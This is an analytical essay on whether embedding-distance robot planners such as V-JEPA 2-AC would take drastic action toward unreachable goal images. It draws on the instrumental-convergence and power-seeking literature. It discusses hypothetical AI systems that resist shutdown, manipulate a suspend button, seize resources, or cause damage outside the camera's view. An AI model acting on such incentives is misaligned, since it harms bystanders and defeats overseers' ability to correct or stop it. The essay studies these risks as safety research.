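# Whether planners that minimize embedding distance over a finite horizon fit the argument that unattainable goals lead to drastic action

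## How a planner pursues a goal image, and what makes a goal infeasible

A world model is a learned network that predicts how a machine's surroundings will change when the machine acts. A planner built on this network proposes a sequence of movements, predicts the result and compares it with the user's goal. In a growing number of robots and simulated agents, the user specifies the goal with a picture of the desired final scene, such as a cup on the left side of a table. The planner then searches for movements that would make the camera's view match the picture.

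A second network, the encoder, turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the image contains. The world model predicts the next embedding rather than the next image's pixels. An embedding-distance planner then chooses the actions whose predicted outcome has the embedding closest to the goal image's. Most of these systems use a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which is why "JEPA" recurs in their names.

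An old argument in AI safety is roughly that a capable optimizer whose objective always leaves something to gain will gather resources and take extreme measures to gain it. This seems to apply to planners that minimize embedding distance to a goal image, because that distance rarely falls to exactly zero, but whether it does depends on how the planner works.

### One planning cycle

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm at Meta that works this way. The system, V-JEPA 2-AC ("AC" stands for "action-conditioned"), is the running example here. The arm has a two-finger gripper and stands at a table in view of one ordinary camera.

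Each cycle begins with a new camera image. The encoder turns this image and the goal image into embeddings, each a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, or about 360,000 numbers. The planner then draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random. An action is a small change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and in the experiments no single action moves the gripper more than about 13 centimetres. For each candidate, the world model predicts the embedding after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the embedding after the second, and continues to the end of the sequence. The number of steps it looks ahead is the planning horizon. The planner scores only the last predicted embedding, by its distance from the goal embedding. Control engineers call this kind of score a terminal cost.

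The planner then ranks the candidate action sequences, keeps the best few and samples new ones around them. This search is called the cross-entropy method. It keeps a normal distribution for each coordinate of each action, starting with mean zero and variance one. After each round, it sets the means and variances to those of the best sequences, so the next samples concentrate in the region that scored well. After several rounds, the planner uses the means as its plan.

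The arm carries out only the first action of that plan. Then the camera takes another image, and the planner makes a new plan over a horizon of the same length. This is called receding-horizon control, or model-predictive control. The number of actions executed between plans is the replanning interval, which is one for V-JEPA 2-AC.

In symbols, the planner looks for

$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_T^*) = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \; \lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

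Here $T$ is the planning horizon, $z$ the embedding of the current image, $s$ the gripper's current position, $z_g$ the embedding of the goal image, and $P$ the world model's prediction after $T$ steps. The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. Other planners square the differences, and *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule in that form.

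The user can express preferences only through $z_g$, because the formula has no term for time, effort or breakage. No step of the cycle checks whether the best distance found is small enough to be worth acting on, so the arm carries out the beginning of the top-ranked sequence however poor it is.

Assran and colleagues give two reasons not to choose a large horizon $T$. Prediction errors accumulate as the model takes its own predictions as input, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with $T$. In support of the first reason, Cui and colleagues prove an upper bound, for a deterministic world, on how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best one, and this bound grows in proportion to $T$. The bound allows large errors without showing that they occur, but it agrees with what engineers find in practice.

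### What V-JEPA 2-AC learned, and how well it works

Assran and colleagues first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, which contains no robot commands. They then froze it and trained the world model on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a tabletop robot arm by remote control. The video was unlabelled, so the model received no rewards, task names or information on whether an attempt had succeeded. It learned how the view changes when the arm moves, but not what anyone would want the arm to do. The clips ran at four frames a second, so one step of the model corresponds to a quarter of a second of recorded motion.

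The team then ran the system, without further training, on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings. The system reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved a held object to a target in 75%. It completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task. The team had manually tried several camera positions before choosing one that worked, so these rates reflect a favourable setup.

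The pick-and-place result also owes much to human help. The planner received three goal images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. Whoever supplied the images had already worked out the order of the task, so the planner only had to reach one nearby goal at a time. In hierarchical planners, a higher level produces these intermediate goals instead. Assran and colleagues say that pick-and-place without intermediate images would require planning over a longer horizon.

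The planning horizon can be as short as one step, as it was in the timed comparison. With 800 samples per round and ten rounds, a single graphics card needed 16 seconds to compute each action, so eighteen steps of pick-and-place took nearly five minutes of computation. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, needed four minutes per action with a tenth of the samples. At a horizon of one, the arm makes whichever single movement brings the predicted view closest to the current goal image, and the planner ignores any later consequences.

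### The planners in use in late 2026

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, appeared in October 2026. It keeps the frozen encoder, the L1 distance and the cross-entropy method, and enlarges nearly everything else. The table compares its largest model with V-JEPA 2-AC, which dates from 2025.

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | RoboJEPA (largest model) |
|---|---|---|
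| Robot video for training the world model | under 62 hours, one type of arm | 15,022 hours, 12 robot platforms, partly simulated |
| Size of the world model | about 300 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Planning horizon | 1 step in the timed comparison | 5 steps |
| Samples per round of search | 800 | 4,096 |
| Replanning interval | 1 action | 2 actions |
| Computation per plan | 16 seconds on one graphics card | several seconds on many |
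| Goal images for pick-and-place | 3 | 1 |
| Success at grasping | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% |
| Success at pick-and-place | 80% (cup), 65% (box) | 27% |

The drop in the last row doesn't show that the newer model is weaker, because the tests differed. The newer planner was given only an image of the finished scene and had to find the grasp, lift and placement without intermediate images. The objects and scoring rules also differed, so the percentages don't measure the same thing.

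Three other planners of the same family appear often in the research literature, mostly in small simulated worlds. They differ in how they prevent collapse, a training failure in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding, making prediction trivially perfect. DINO-WM uses a ready-made image encoder and never changes it. PLDM trains its own encoder and adds penalty terms that keep the embeddings spread out. *LeWorldModel* (2026) also learns from raw pixels but uses only one such penalty.

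LeWorldModel and DINO-WM are both in current use. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) tested both with the same cross-entropy search on a shared test platform. LeWorldModel succeeded in 86% of attempts at moving a dot between two rooms, and DINO-WM in almost 100%. With a simulated two-joint arm, LeWorldModel succeeded in 82% and DINO-WM in 77%. On a task with a cube, LeWorldModel succeeded in 70% of attempts, but random actions succeeded in 46%. PLDM is still available on the platform, but the comparison leaves it out. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses LeWorldModel as the baseline to improve on, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) tested both LeWorldModel and DINO-WM as planners for self-driving cars.

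Newer work changes the search more than the objective. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) scores a complete action sequence by predicting its final embedding in one query, whereas older planners step through every state in between. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) adds a learned policy that proposes actions for the world model to evaluate, and reports 46.2% success on long-horizon tasks, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPA planners.

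### Four kinds of infeasible goal

A goal is infeasible when the agent cannot reach it with the means and time available. Several different situations fit this definition, and the argument about extreme measures applies very differently to each.

Some goals are reachable by ordinary movements but lie beyond the planning horizon. Zholus and colleagues built an example in a simulated kitchen. The goal image shows a bag of flour about ten to fifteen centimetres further along the counter, with the arm back in its starting pose. Any movement towards the bag at first makes the view less like the goal image. The arm has to take a detour that increases the distance from the goal image before reducing it below what the direct route allows. A planner with a one-step horizon would rank staying still above this detour. With a five-step horizon, the planner began to succeed once the world model had received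 enough training.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, measured the effect in a world of two rooms joined by a doorway. A planner using plain embedding distance succeeded in 21 of 25 cases when the start and goal were in the same room, but in only 6 of 25 when the goal was in the other room. In the failed run they illustrate, the agent stayed in its own room until time ran out. With the same world model and search, a learned cost raised the number of successes in the other-room cases from 6 to 24, so the agent was capable of reaching those goals. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a related weakness for a robot arm, where L1 distances between embeddings give poor guidance when the arm is far from the goal.

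The agent can reach other goals only by extraordinary means. Suppose the goal image shows a cup in front of the arm, while the real cup stands half a metre beyond the arm's reach. No normal movement will fetch it, but the arm might bring it closer by pushing against the table until the surface tilts and the cup slides, along with anything else on the table outside the camera's view. A more capable machine might find a person to hand over the cup, or it might take control of a second robot.

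Other goals are impossible by any means, even though the goal image shows an ordinary scene. Suppose a photograph from this morning shows a tall candle that has since burned down to a stub. The wax can't be restored, but the planner compares images, so a new candle of the same make would match the goal image. If a shop across town has one, the goal can be reached by extraordinary means. It stays impossible only if no substitute exists or there is no time to fetch one. Which goals are impossible therefore depends on the agent's power, and a goal that a tabletop arm can't reach may be achievable, with enough effort, by a more powerful agent.

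Finally, a goal image may correspond to no physical state. An edited photograph can show a cup hanging in mid-air, and an image generator can draw a gripper whose fingers pass through the cup. Goal images from two cameras may also match no single arrangement of the table if they were taken at different moments. Some planners don't use a goal image at all. Oberweger and colleagues compute a goal embedding from the present scene and a target position for the object, but a real scene might never produce exactly that embedding.

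We can learn little about the last three classes from published success rates, because researchers usually choose goals that they know to be feasible. Zholus and colleagues moved the arm through a fixed motion, put the object in place by hand and photographed the result. Choromanska used views that a car had recorded a little later on the same drive. The planners' failures in these experiments were therefore on feasible goals. They show what a planner does when it doesn't plan far enough ahead or predicts inaccurately, but not what a stronger planner would do with a goal that it could reach only by doing great harm to everything else.

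The argument about extreme measures applies most strongly to goals that only extraordinary means can reach. If the goal is only beyond the planning horizon, a planner that looks further ahead would reach it with ordinary movements. If nothing can bring the goal about, an extreme measure can at most reduce the residual distance, the smallest distance to the goal that the agent can reach. A powerful enough optimizer might still try to reduce it, but the gain is uncertain and often small. When the cup is beyond the arm's reach, however, the planner can succeed only by tilting the table. The effective plan is therefore also the destructive one, and a better search is more likely to find it.

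The question is whether an embedding-distance planner with a finite horizon would take drastic action when given such a goal. Drastic action here means acquiring resources or control, or accepting large side effects, for a gain on the objective that the designers would not have thought worth it. For this to happen, the drastic plan must lower the distance that the planner minimizes, and do so within the planning horizon. The machine must be able to carry out the plan, the plan must survive each round of replanning, and the world model must predict the plan's outcome well enough for the plan to rank first. If one of these conditions fails today, the cause may be the planner's design or only the weakness of current models. Better models would remove any protection that comes only from that weakness.

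## The argument that unattainable goals lead to extreme measures

People with very different goals often need the same things. A novelist and a baker, for example, would both do better with more money, and both must stay alive to finish their work. The argument about extreme measures begins by applying this idea to machines. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them unless designers explicitly counteract them.

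The goal itself can be harmless, as in the example of a chess-playing robot in a later version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot would come to pursue computing power, which it needs to choose its moves, and money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors. A system able to copy itself would also have a reason to spread its copies out, so that losing one would matter less.

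The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not want anything that humans want. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of such means resembles Omohundro's: survival, an unchanged goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

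*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the part about resources mathematically. It divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, spends and gains resources there, and scores the final state of each region separately. Suppose that nothing that happens in one region changes the agent's score, and that the agent could gather resources there and recover whatever it spent doing so, as solar panels eventually generate the energy used to build them. Gathering those resources can't lower the agent's score, and it raises the score if the best plan for the other regions needs them. The agent therefore has no reason to leave the region alone, even if people live there, unless its objective supplies one.

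### Why a modest goal does not help

An obvious remedy is to give the machine a small goal that it can finish. Nate Soares explained why this may fail in a talk at Google, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares, who then led the institute, borrowed an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose that Mickey does this by writing a program with the following score:

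$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The program searches the broom's available actions for one with a high expected score. The score can't exceed 1, and filling a second cauldron adds nothing to it, so it seems the broom should stop once the first cauldron is full.

But the broom maximizes its *expected* score, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full. If the program assigns that a probability of 99.9%, another bucket might still raise it a little, since the cauldron might have a slow leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. A broom with spare time and water would use them to guard against such possibilities, because its score depends on nothing else. The limit on the score doesn't prevent this, since the expected score reaches that limit only at complete certainty.

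Bostrom makes the same point about counting in *Superintelligence* (2014). His example is a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't rule out that it miscounted or that its memories are false. Checking again lowers the chance of error slightly, and so does building more equipment to check with, so the machine always gains something by continuing after the job is done. This is the over-verification problem. A person would stop after a recount or two because further checking takes time away from other things they want, but the machine has no other goal that would make it stop.

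Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. The AI ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with a 0.999 probability. If for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more erg (a very small unit of energy), an agent that always prefers the better plan will use all the energy it can get.

A rule telling the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success permits it to paint the car and stop, but Arbital points out that the rule also permits a plan that consumes a galaxy to reach a 99.999999% chance. An AI able to rewrite itself could even satisfy the rule by becoming a maximizer. The article calls the missing property mild optimization, meaning that the system doesn't try too hard. One partial proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes instead of steering towards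 the best one.

The broom, the paperclip machine and the car painter may well have succeeded, but they continue because they can't be certain. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't represent this uncertainty, because its world model predicts a single embedding and attaches no probability to it. The planner therefore can't gain anything by checking its work. It can gain only by reducing the distance to the goal image, which rarely falls to zero. So, like the broom, the planner usually has something left to gain, although it doesn't estimate any probabilities.

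### Six premises

For the broom to flood the workshop, several things have to be true at once. The argument needs each of these premises:

1. Some further gain on the objective is always available.
2. Resources, control or survival would deliver that gain.
3. The gain arrives within the time that the agent counts.
4. The agent's possible actions include measures of this kind.
5. The agent can predict what these measures would achieve, and can carry them out.
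6. Nothing in the objective offsets the harm.

The broom example satisfies all six premises, mostly by assumption. Premise 1 holds because there is doubt about whether the cauldron is full, and premise 2 holds because extra water can reduce that doubt. The score has no deadline, so a late gain counts as much as an early one. The broom has arms and buckets, and the program predicts well enough to account for what they can do.

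Premise 6 holds because the broom's score omits things Mickey cares about. Soares compares it with a fuller list, which subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk, he also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues more generally that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can influence, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Anything people care about among those other variables is then unprotected.

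The broom can likewise have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, if it predicts that the cauldron would be empty afterward. Soares considers adding a suspend button to the score, so that the broom earns a point for being suspended when someone has pressed the button. The broom would then have a reason to influence whether anyone presses it, depending on whether suspension or a full cauldron is easier to achieve. Adjusting the score so that both outcomes are worth the same removes this reason, but the broom would then approve an update that deletes the button from its code.

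An unattainable goal supplies only premise 1. Suppose a thermostat is set to 25 degrees in January, in a room that never gets that warm because the window is broken. A further gain is always available, so the thermostat runs the heater all day, which is the most extreme measure it has. More money would help, since someone could use it to repair the window, but the thermostat can't buy a repair and couldn't predict the effect if it could. Premises 4 and 5 therefore fail, and the thermostat stays harmless no matter how cold the room gets.

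The same distinction separates Omohundro's chess robot from an ordinary chess program. The robot can go shopping for books, but the program searches only legal moves, so even in a hopeless position its search never includes a plan to acquire a faster computer. This is true even of a program far stronger than any human player, because its strength comes from searching legal moves well.

Premise 1 also doesn't require an unattainable goal, since the broom's cauldron is already full. An unattainable goal can, however, change the size of the gain. The broom at 99.9% can gain at most a thousandth of a point, so even a small penalty for wasted water in its score would make it stop. When a cup stands half a metre beyond a robot arm's reach, most of the possible improvement remains, so a penalty would have to be much larger to outweigh it. But if no action can reduce the remaining distance, premise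 1 fails even though the goal is unattainable.

In the example of the arm and the cup, premise 2 applies on a small scale. Tilting the table gives the arm control over something the user never meant it to move, and that control brings the cup closer. Whether the planner would tilt the table depends on the remaining premises. Premise 6 holds for damage outside the camera's view. Breaking an object in view would usually make the camera image less like the goal image, which offers some protection against visible damage.

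### The power-seeking theorem

Premise 2 has the most formal support. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether keeping options open is useful for most goals or only for the goals people tend to think of. They used Markov decision processes, models made of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

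Their main example is a small graph. In simplified form, with new labels, it looks like this:

```
             +--> off           (the agent stays off for good)
             |
   start ----+--> left room:    L1 <--> L2   (it can stay in L1 only)
             |
             +--> right room:   R1 <--> R2   (it can stay in either)
```

The agent chooses once between the three branches and can't come back. In the right room it can stay in R1, stay in R2 or move between them. In the left room it has the same choices, except that it can't stay in L2 and has to return to L1 after every visit.

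Now suppose the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only where it ends up matters. L2 has a reward of 10, R2 has a reward of 9, and every other state has none. The agent can be in L2 only every second step, so going left averages 5. It goes right instead, where it can collect 9 at every step. If we swap the two rewards, the right room averages 10 and the left room 4.5, so the agent still goes right.

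The left room never has this advantage, because whenever left is the best choice, exchanging the two rooms' rewards makes right the best choice. Some rewards, such as those in the example, favour right both before and after the exchange. Across all the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to the states, right is therefore best at least as often as left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions favouring an action.

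Their main theorem extends the exchange argument to many other graphs. Suppose that one group of long-run destinations contains a copy of another group, with the states relabelled, and that neither overlaps with the remaining destinations. Then for most reward functions, an agent maximizing average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger group. Shutdown is a special case because it is a single state with no exit, while staying on leaves all the other destinations open. If the only reward in the graph above is a point on one state, the agent does best to switch off if that state is "off" and to keep running if it is L1, L2, R1 or R2. They draw the same conclusion for the video game Pac-Man, where a player that dies reaches one "game over" state and a player that survives can reach thousands of others.

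They also define power as a number. For a state $s$ it is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in $s$ can collect under $R$, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the total finite. Power is thus how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. R1 has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two draws.

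The theorem applies only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes, and the result about shutdown is for agents that value the distant future as much as the present. In some worlds, seeking power is a detour that isn't optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power disempowers others.

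The theorem is also hard to apply to a goal image. Embedding distance gives similar scores to scenes that the encoder maps close together. If we reassign those scores to scenes at random, the new scores will almost never match the embedding distance to any image. "Most reward functions" are therefore mostly objectives that an embedding-distance planner could never have. The theorem makes premise 2 plausible for agents in general, but for a particular goal image we have to ask whether more control would reduce the distance.

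### From useful means to likely behaviour

Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that some means are useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Two philosophers have criticized this step. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, yet few people try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since this would delay the milk. The example counts against premise 2 during the delivery, but once the milk has arrived, the agent could still gain by checking that it really had. A goal with a fixed deadline would remove this incentive.

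Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the step into two inferences. The first is that many agents will pursue power because it would help with many goals. The second is that many will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks control of the world. Arguments that power would help with many goals don't establish that agents will pursue it to that degree, and Thorstad holds that the argument for catastrophe needs this stronger claim.

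This criticism matters less for the question about embedding-distance planners, which covers drastic action on any scale. A robot arm that tips over a table to move a cup has acted drastically, even though it disempowers no one. But something can still be useful without being worth pursuing, and Gallow tries to measure that gap. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws Sia's desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices we should then expect from Sia.

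In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to choose either, because for any desires that favour the first option, equally probable desires favour the second. With three or more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases. Sia is more likely to choose options whose results are predictable, to keep its desires as they are, and to make choices that leave it more choices later. The first bias can be small. In one illustration with three options that differ in predictability, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

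The bias towards later choices is consistent with the work of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow warns against reading it as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing opens up more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also points out that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

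One reply is that Gallow's models of single decisions can't capture convergence, because resources and technology matter for improving an agent's position in later decisions. Gallow's models of repeated decisions answer part of this objection, but they contain no resources that make later actions more effective. As for the point about likelihood, Tarsney (2025) remarks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

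In Gallow's argument, Sia can also have desires about its own actions, which an embedding-distance planner can't. If Sia enjoys calculating the digits of pi, it may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize resources. V-JEPA 2-AC's cost depends only on the final predicted embedding, so a drastic plan scores the same as a mild one that ends in the same view. A designer could add a separate penalty on drastic actions, which would count against premise 6.

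Thorstad doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by counting possible goals. Suppose we replace the off state in the graph above with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same counting argument most reward functions favour going in. If we accept this, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, the number of states no longer matters, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown loses its basis.

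Thorstad's second objection concerns the reassigned rewards. An agent that values being off at 3, each state in the left room at 2 and each state in the right room at 1 will switch itself off. Most rearrangements of these values would keep it running, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares this with someone who helps an old woman across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make the helper lucky not to be a criminal. Training and design also shape an agent's values, so we can't treat every rearrangement as equally probable.

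Dismissing the theorem on these grounds would be a mistake, since Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers try to specify good rewards.

They add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. For a planner with a goal image, though, we can write down the cost and examine which actions lower it.

Thorstad's other main reason for optimism is that agents usually have several aims. Russell imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which refused it on moral grounds. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act, but it shows that a model trained on human text can recognize what an instruction leaves out. V-JEPA 2-AC learned only how scenes change when a robot arm moves, so it has no comparable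 way to recognize such omissions.

### When convergence predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis, using a decision tree made up of the agent's choices, chance events and an outcome at the end of each path. An agent's power in a given position is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney draws the agent's preferences at random, with no bias towards any outcome, and asks which positions it will choose.

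If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get about the same one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power fit less exactly, because an exact fit would require them to help with every possible goal.

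Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, in such cases, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts the agent's choice regardless of what it wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, over the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

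A planner that must match one picture is closer to an agent whose goal is a single outcome. General-purpose power helps it only as far as that power helps produce the pictured scene. If the cup is beyond the arm's reach, a longer stick would help more than a large sum of money.

Tarsney finds convergence most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless seeking it has serious drawbacks or their prospects without it are already very good. Convergence is much less predictive in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

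A tabletop arm is far from having absolute power, so this result gives little reason to expect it to seek power. However, an infeasible goal removes one of Tarsney's two exceptions. An agent that can reach its goal by ordinary means already has good prospects and little to gain from more power. When only extraordinary means will work, its prospects without them are poor, and their downsides are the only remaining reason not to use them. For an embedding-distance planner, those downsides count only if they appear in the predicted view at the end of the plan.

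## What an unreachable target does to the cost being minimized

A machine that earns a point for every paperclip can always raise its score by making another. An embedding-distance planner can improve only until the distance reaches zero, so the most it can gain is the distance it starts with. When the goal is infeasible, it gains less, because it can't get closer than the residual distance.

Where the distance stops depends on the means available. If $A$ is a set of action sequences open to the planner, the residual distance for that set is

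$$r(A) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here the world model's prediction stands in for the real outcome. Adding sequences to $A$ can lower $r(A)$ but never raise it. Let $A_{\text{ord}}$ contain only ordinary movements and $A_{\text{all}}$ contain drastic ones as well. The drastic measures then improve the best available score by

$$g = r(A_{\text{ord}}) - r(A_{\text{all}})$$

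If $g$ is zero, a drastic plan can at best tie with an ordinary one. If $g$ is positive, however small, the lowest-cost plan is drastic. For example, a plan that tips over the table and ends at a distance of 499.9 beats an ordinary plan that ends at 500. A search by random sampling may miss such a small gain, but the cost has no threshold below which gains are ignored.

When the candle has burned down and there is no substitute, the residual distance is large, but $g$ is zero if no measure can bring the view any closer to the picture. For a cup within the arm's reach, $g$ is close to zero because ordinary movements already reduce the distance nearly as far as possible. For the cup half a metre out of reach, $g$ is large. A large residual distance is therefore not evidence that drastic measures would reduce it further, or that premise 1 holds.

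### Why a hopeless goal adds no urgency

The cross-entropy method uses the costs only to rank the sampled plans. If three plans cost 3, 5 and 9, and a worse situation raises the costs to 1,003, 1,005 and 1,009, the search keeps the same plans. Squaring the costs, or applying any other function that rises with the cost, also leaves the order and the choice unchanged. The method therefore has no counterpart to the way people who are about to fail sometimes take risks they would otherwise refuse.

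Sometimes an infeasible goal does nothing more than add a constant of this kind. The L1 distance is a sum over the embedding's coordinates, so we can split it into the coordinates $C$ that the arm's actions can change and the coordinates $U$ that they can't. Writing $p$ for the predicted embedding:

$$\lVert p - z_g \rVert_1 = \sum_{i \in C} |p_i - z_{g,i}| \;+\; \sum_{i \in U} |p_i - z_{g,i}|$$

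The sum over $U$ is the same for every plan, so it does not affect their ranking. If everything impossible about the goal image fell into those coordinates, the planner would act as though the impossible part were missing. Real encoders mix features across coordinates, so an impossible element can change the ranking and produce odd movements. This is a reason to expect strange plans, but not more drastic ones in particular.

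Another common search, model predictive path integral control or MPPI, does use the costs themselves. It averages the sampled plans, and gives plan $i$, with cost $J_i$, a weight proportional to

$$w_i \propto \exp(-J_i/\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting called the temperature. Adding a constant to every cost multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels out in the average. Multiplying the costs does matter. At a temperature of 1, a plan that is one unit cheaper than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and if we multiply all costs by ten, it gets about 22,000 times the weight.

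A distant goal can make an MPPI planner with a squared-distance cost favour the better plan more strongly. Suppose the goal lies on a line, where one plan ends at 0.5 and a better one at 0.6. If the goal is at 1, the squared distances are 0.25 and 0.16, and the better plan gets 1.09 times the weight of the other. If the goal is at 10, they are 90.25 and 88.36, and the ratio rises to 6.6. With plain distances, the difference is 0.1 in both cases and the ratio stays at 1.1. Even with squared distances, the distant goal only moves the planner closer to the plan that already ranked first, which the cross-entropy method favours at any distance.

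Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome doesn't change what an expected utility maximizer chooses either, because it changes the expected utility of every option by the same amount. Mickey's broom would flood the workshop whether a full cauldron scored 1 and an empty one 0, or a full one scored −999 and an empty one −1,000. The argument about extreme measures requires only that the drastic plan rank slightly ahead of the alternatives, with nothing counting against it, so it applies even if the agent isn't desperate.

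### Planning with a distribution over outcomes

Unlike the broom, V-JEPA 2-AC has no uncertainty to reduce. A plan that places the cup and then inspects it scores the same as one that places the cup and waits, if both end in the same view.

This changes if the world model predicts a range of outcomes. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, proposes a variational JEPA, which predicts a probability distribution over future embeddings. The planner then minimizes the expected cost of a plan. For a squared distance and a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and covariance $\Sigma(a)$, the expected cost is

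$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z - z_g \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \mu(a) - z_g \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma(a)$$

The first term on the right is the cost that a planner without uncertainty would use. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma(a)$, is the total variance of the predicted embedding. Huang proves that if the covariance is the same for every action, the planner chooses the same action as one that considers only the mean, because the variance adds only a constant. The result extends to plans of several steps if the actions don't affect how uncertainty builds up.

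Actions often affect how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose the arm can set the cup down on a crowded table, where something may knock it, with a squared distance of 4 and a variance of 3. Or it can first sweep the other objects off the table, out of the camera's view, with a squared distance of 4.5 and a variance of 1. The expected cost is the sum of the two, 7 for the first plan and 5.5 for the second, so the planner clears the table even though the predicted average result is slightly farther from the goal. Control over the surroundings usually makes outcomes more predictable, so a probabilistic planner can gain from it even when the average outcome doesn't improve. This strengthens premise 2. Huang notes that designers can also penalize variance or the worst outcomes. Such a penalty would increase the benefit of control further.

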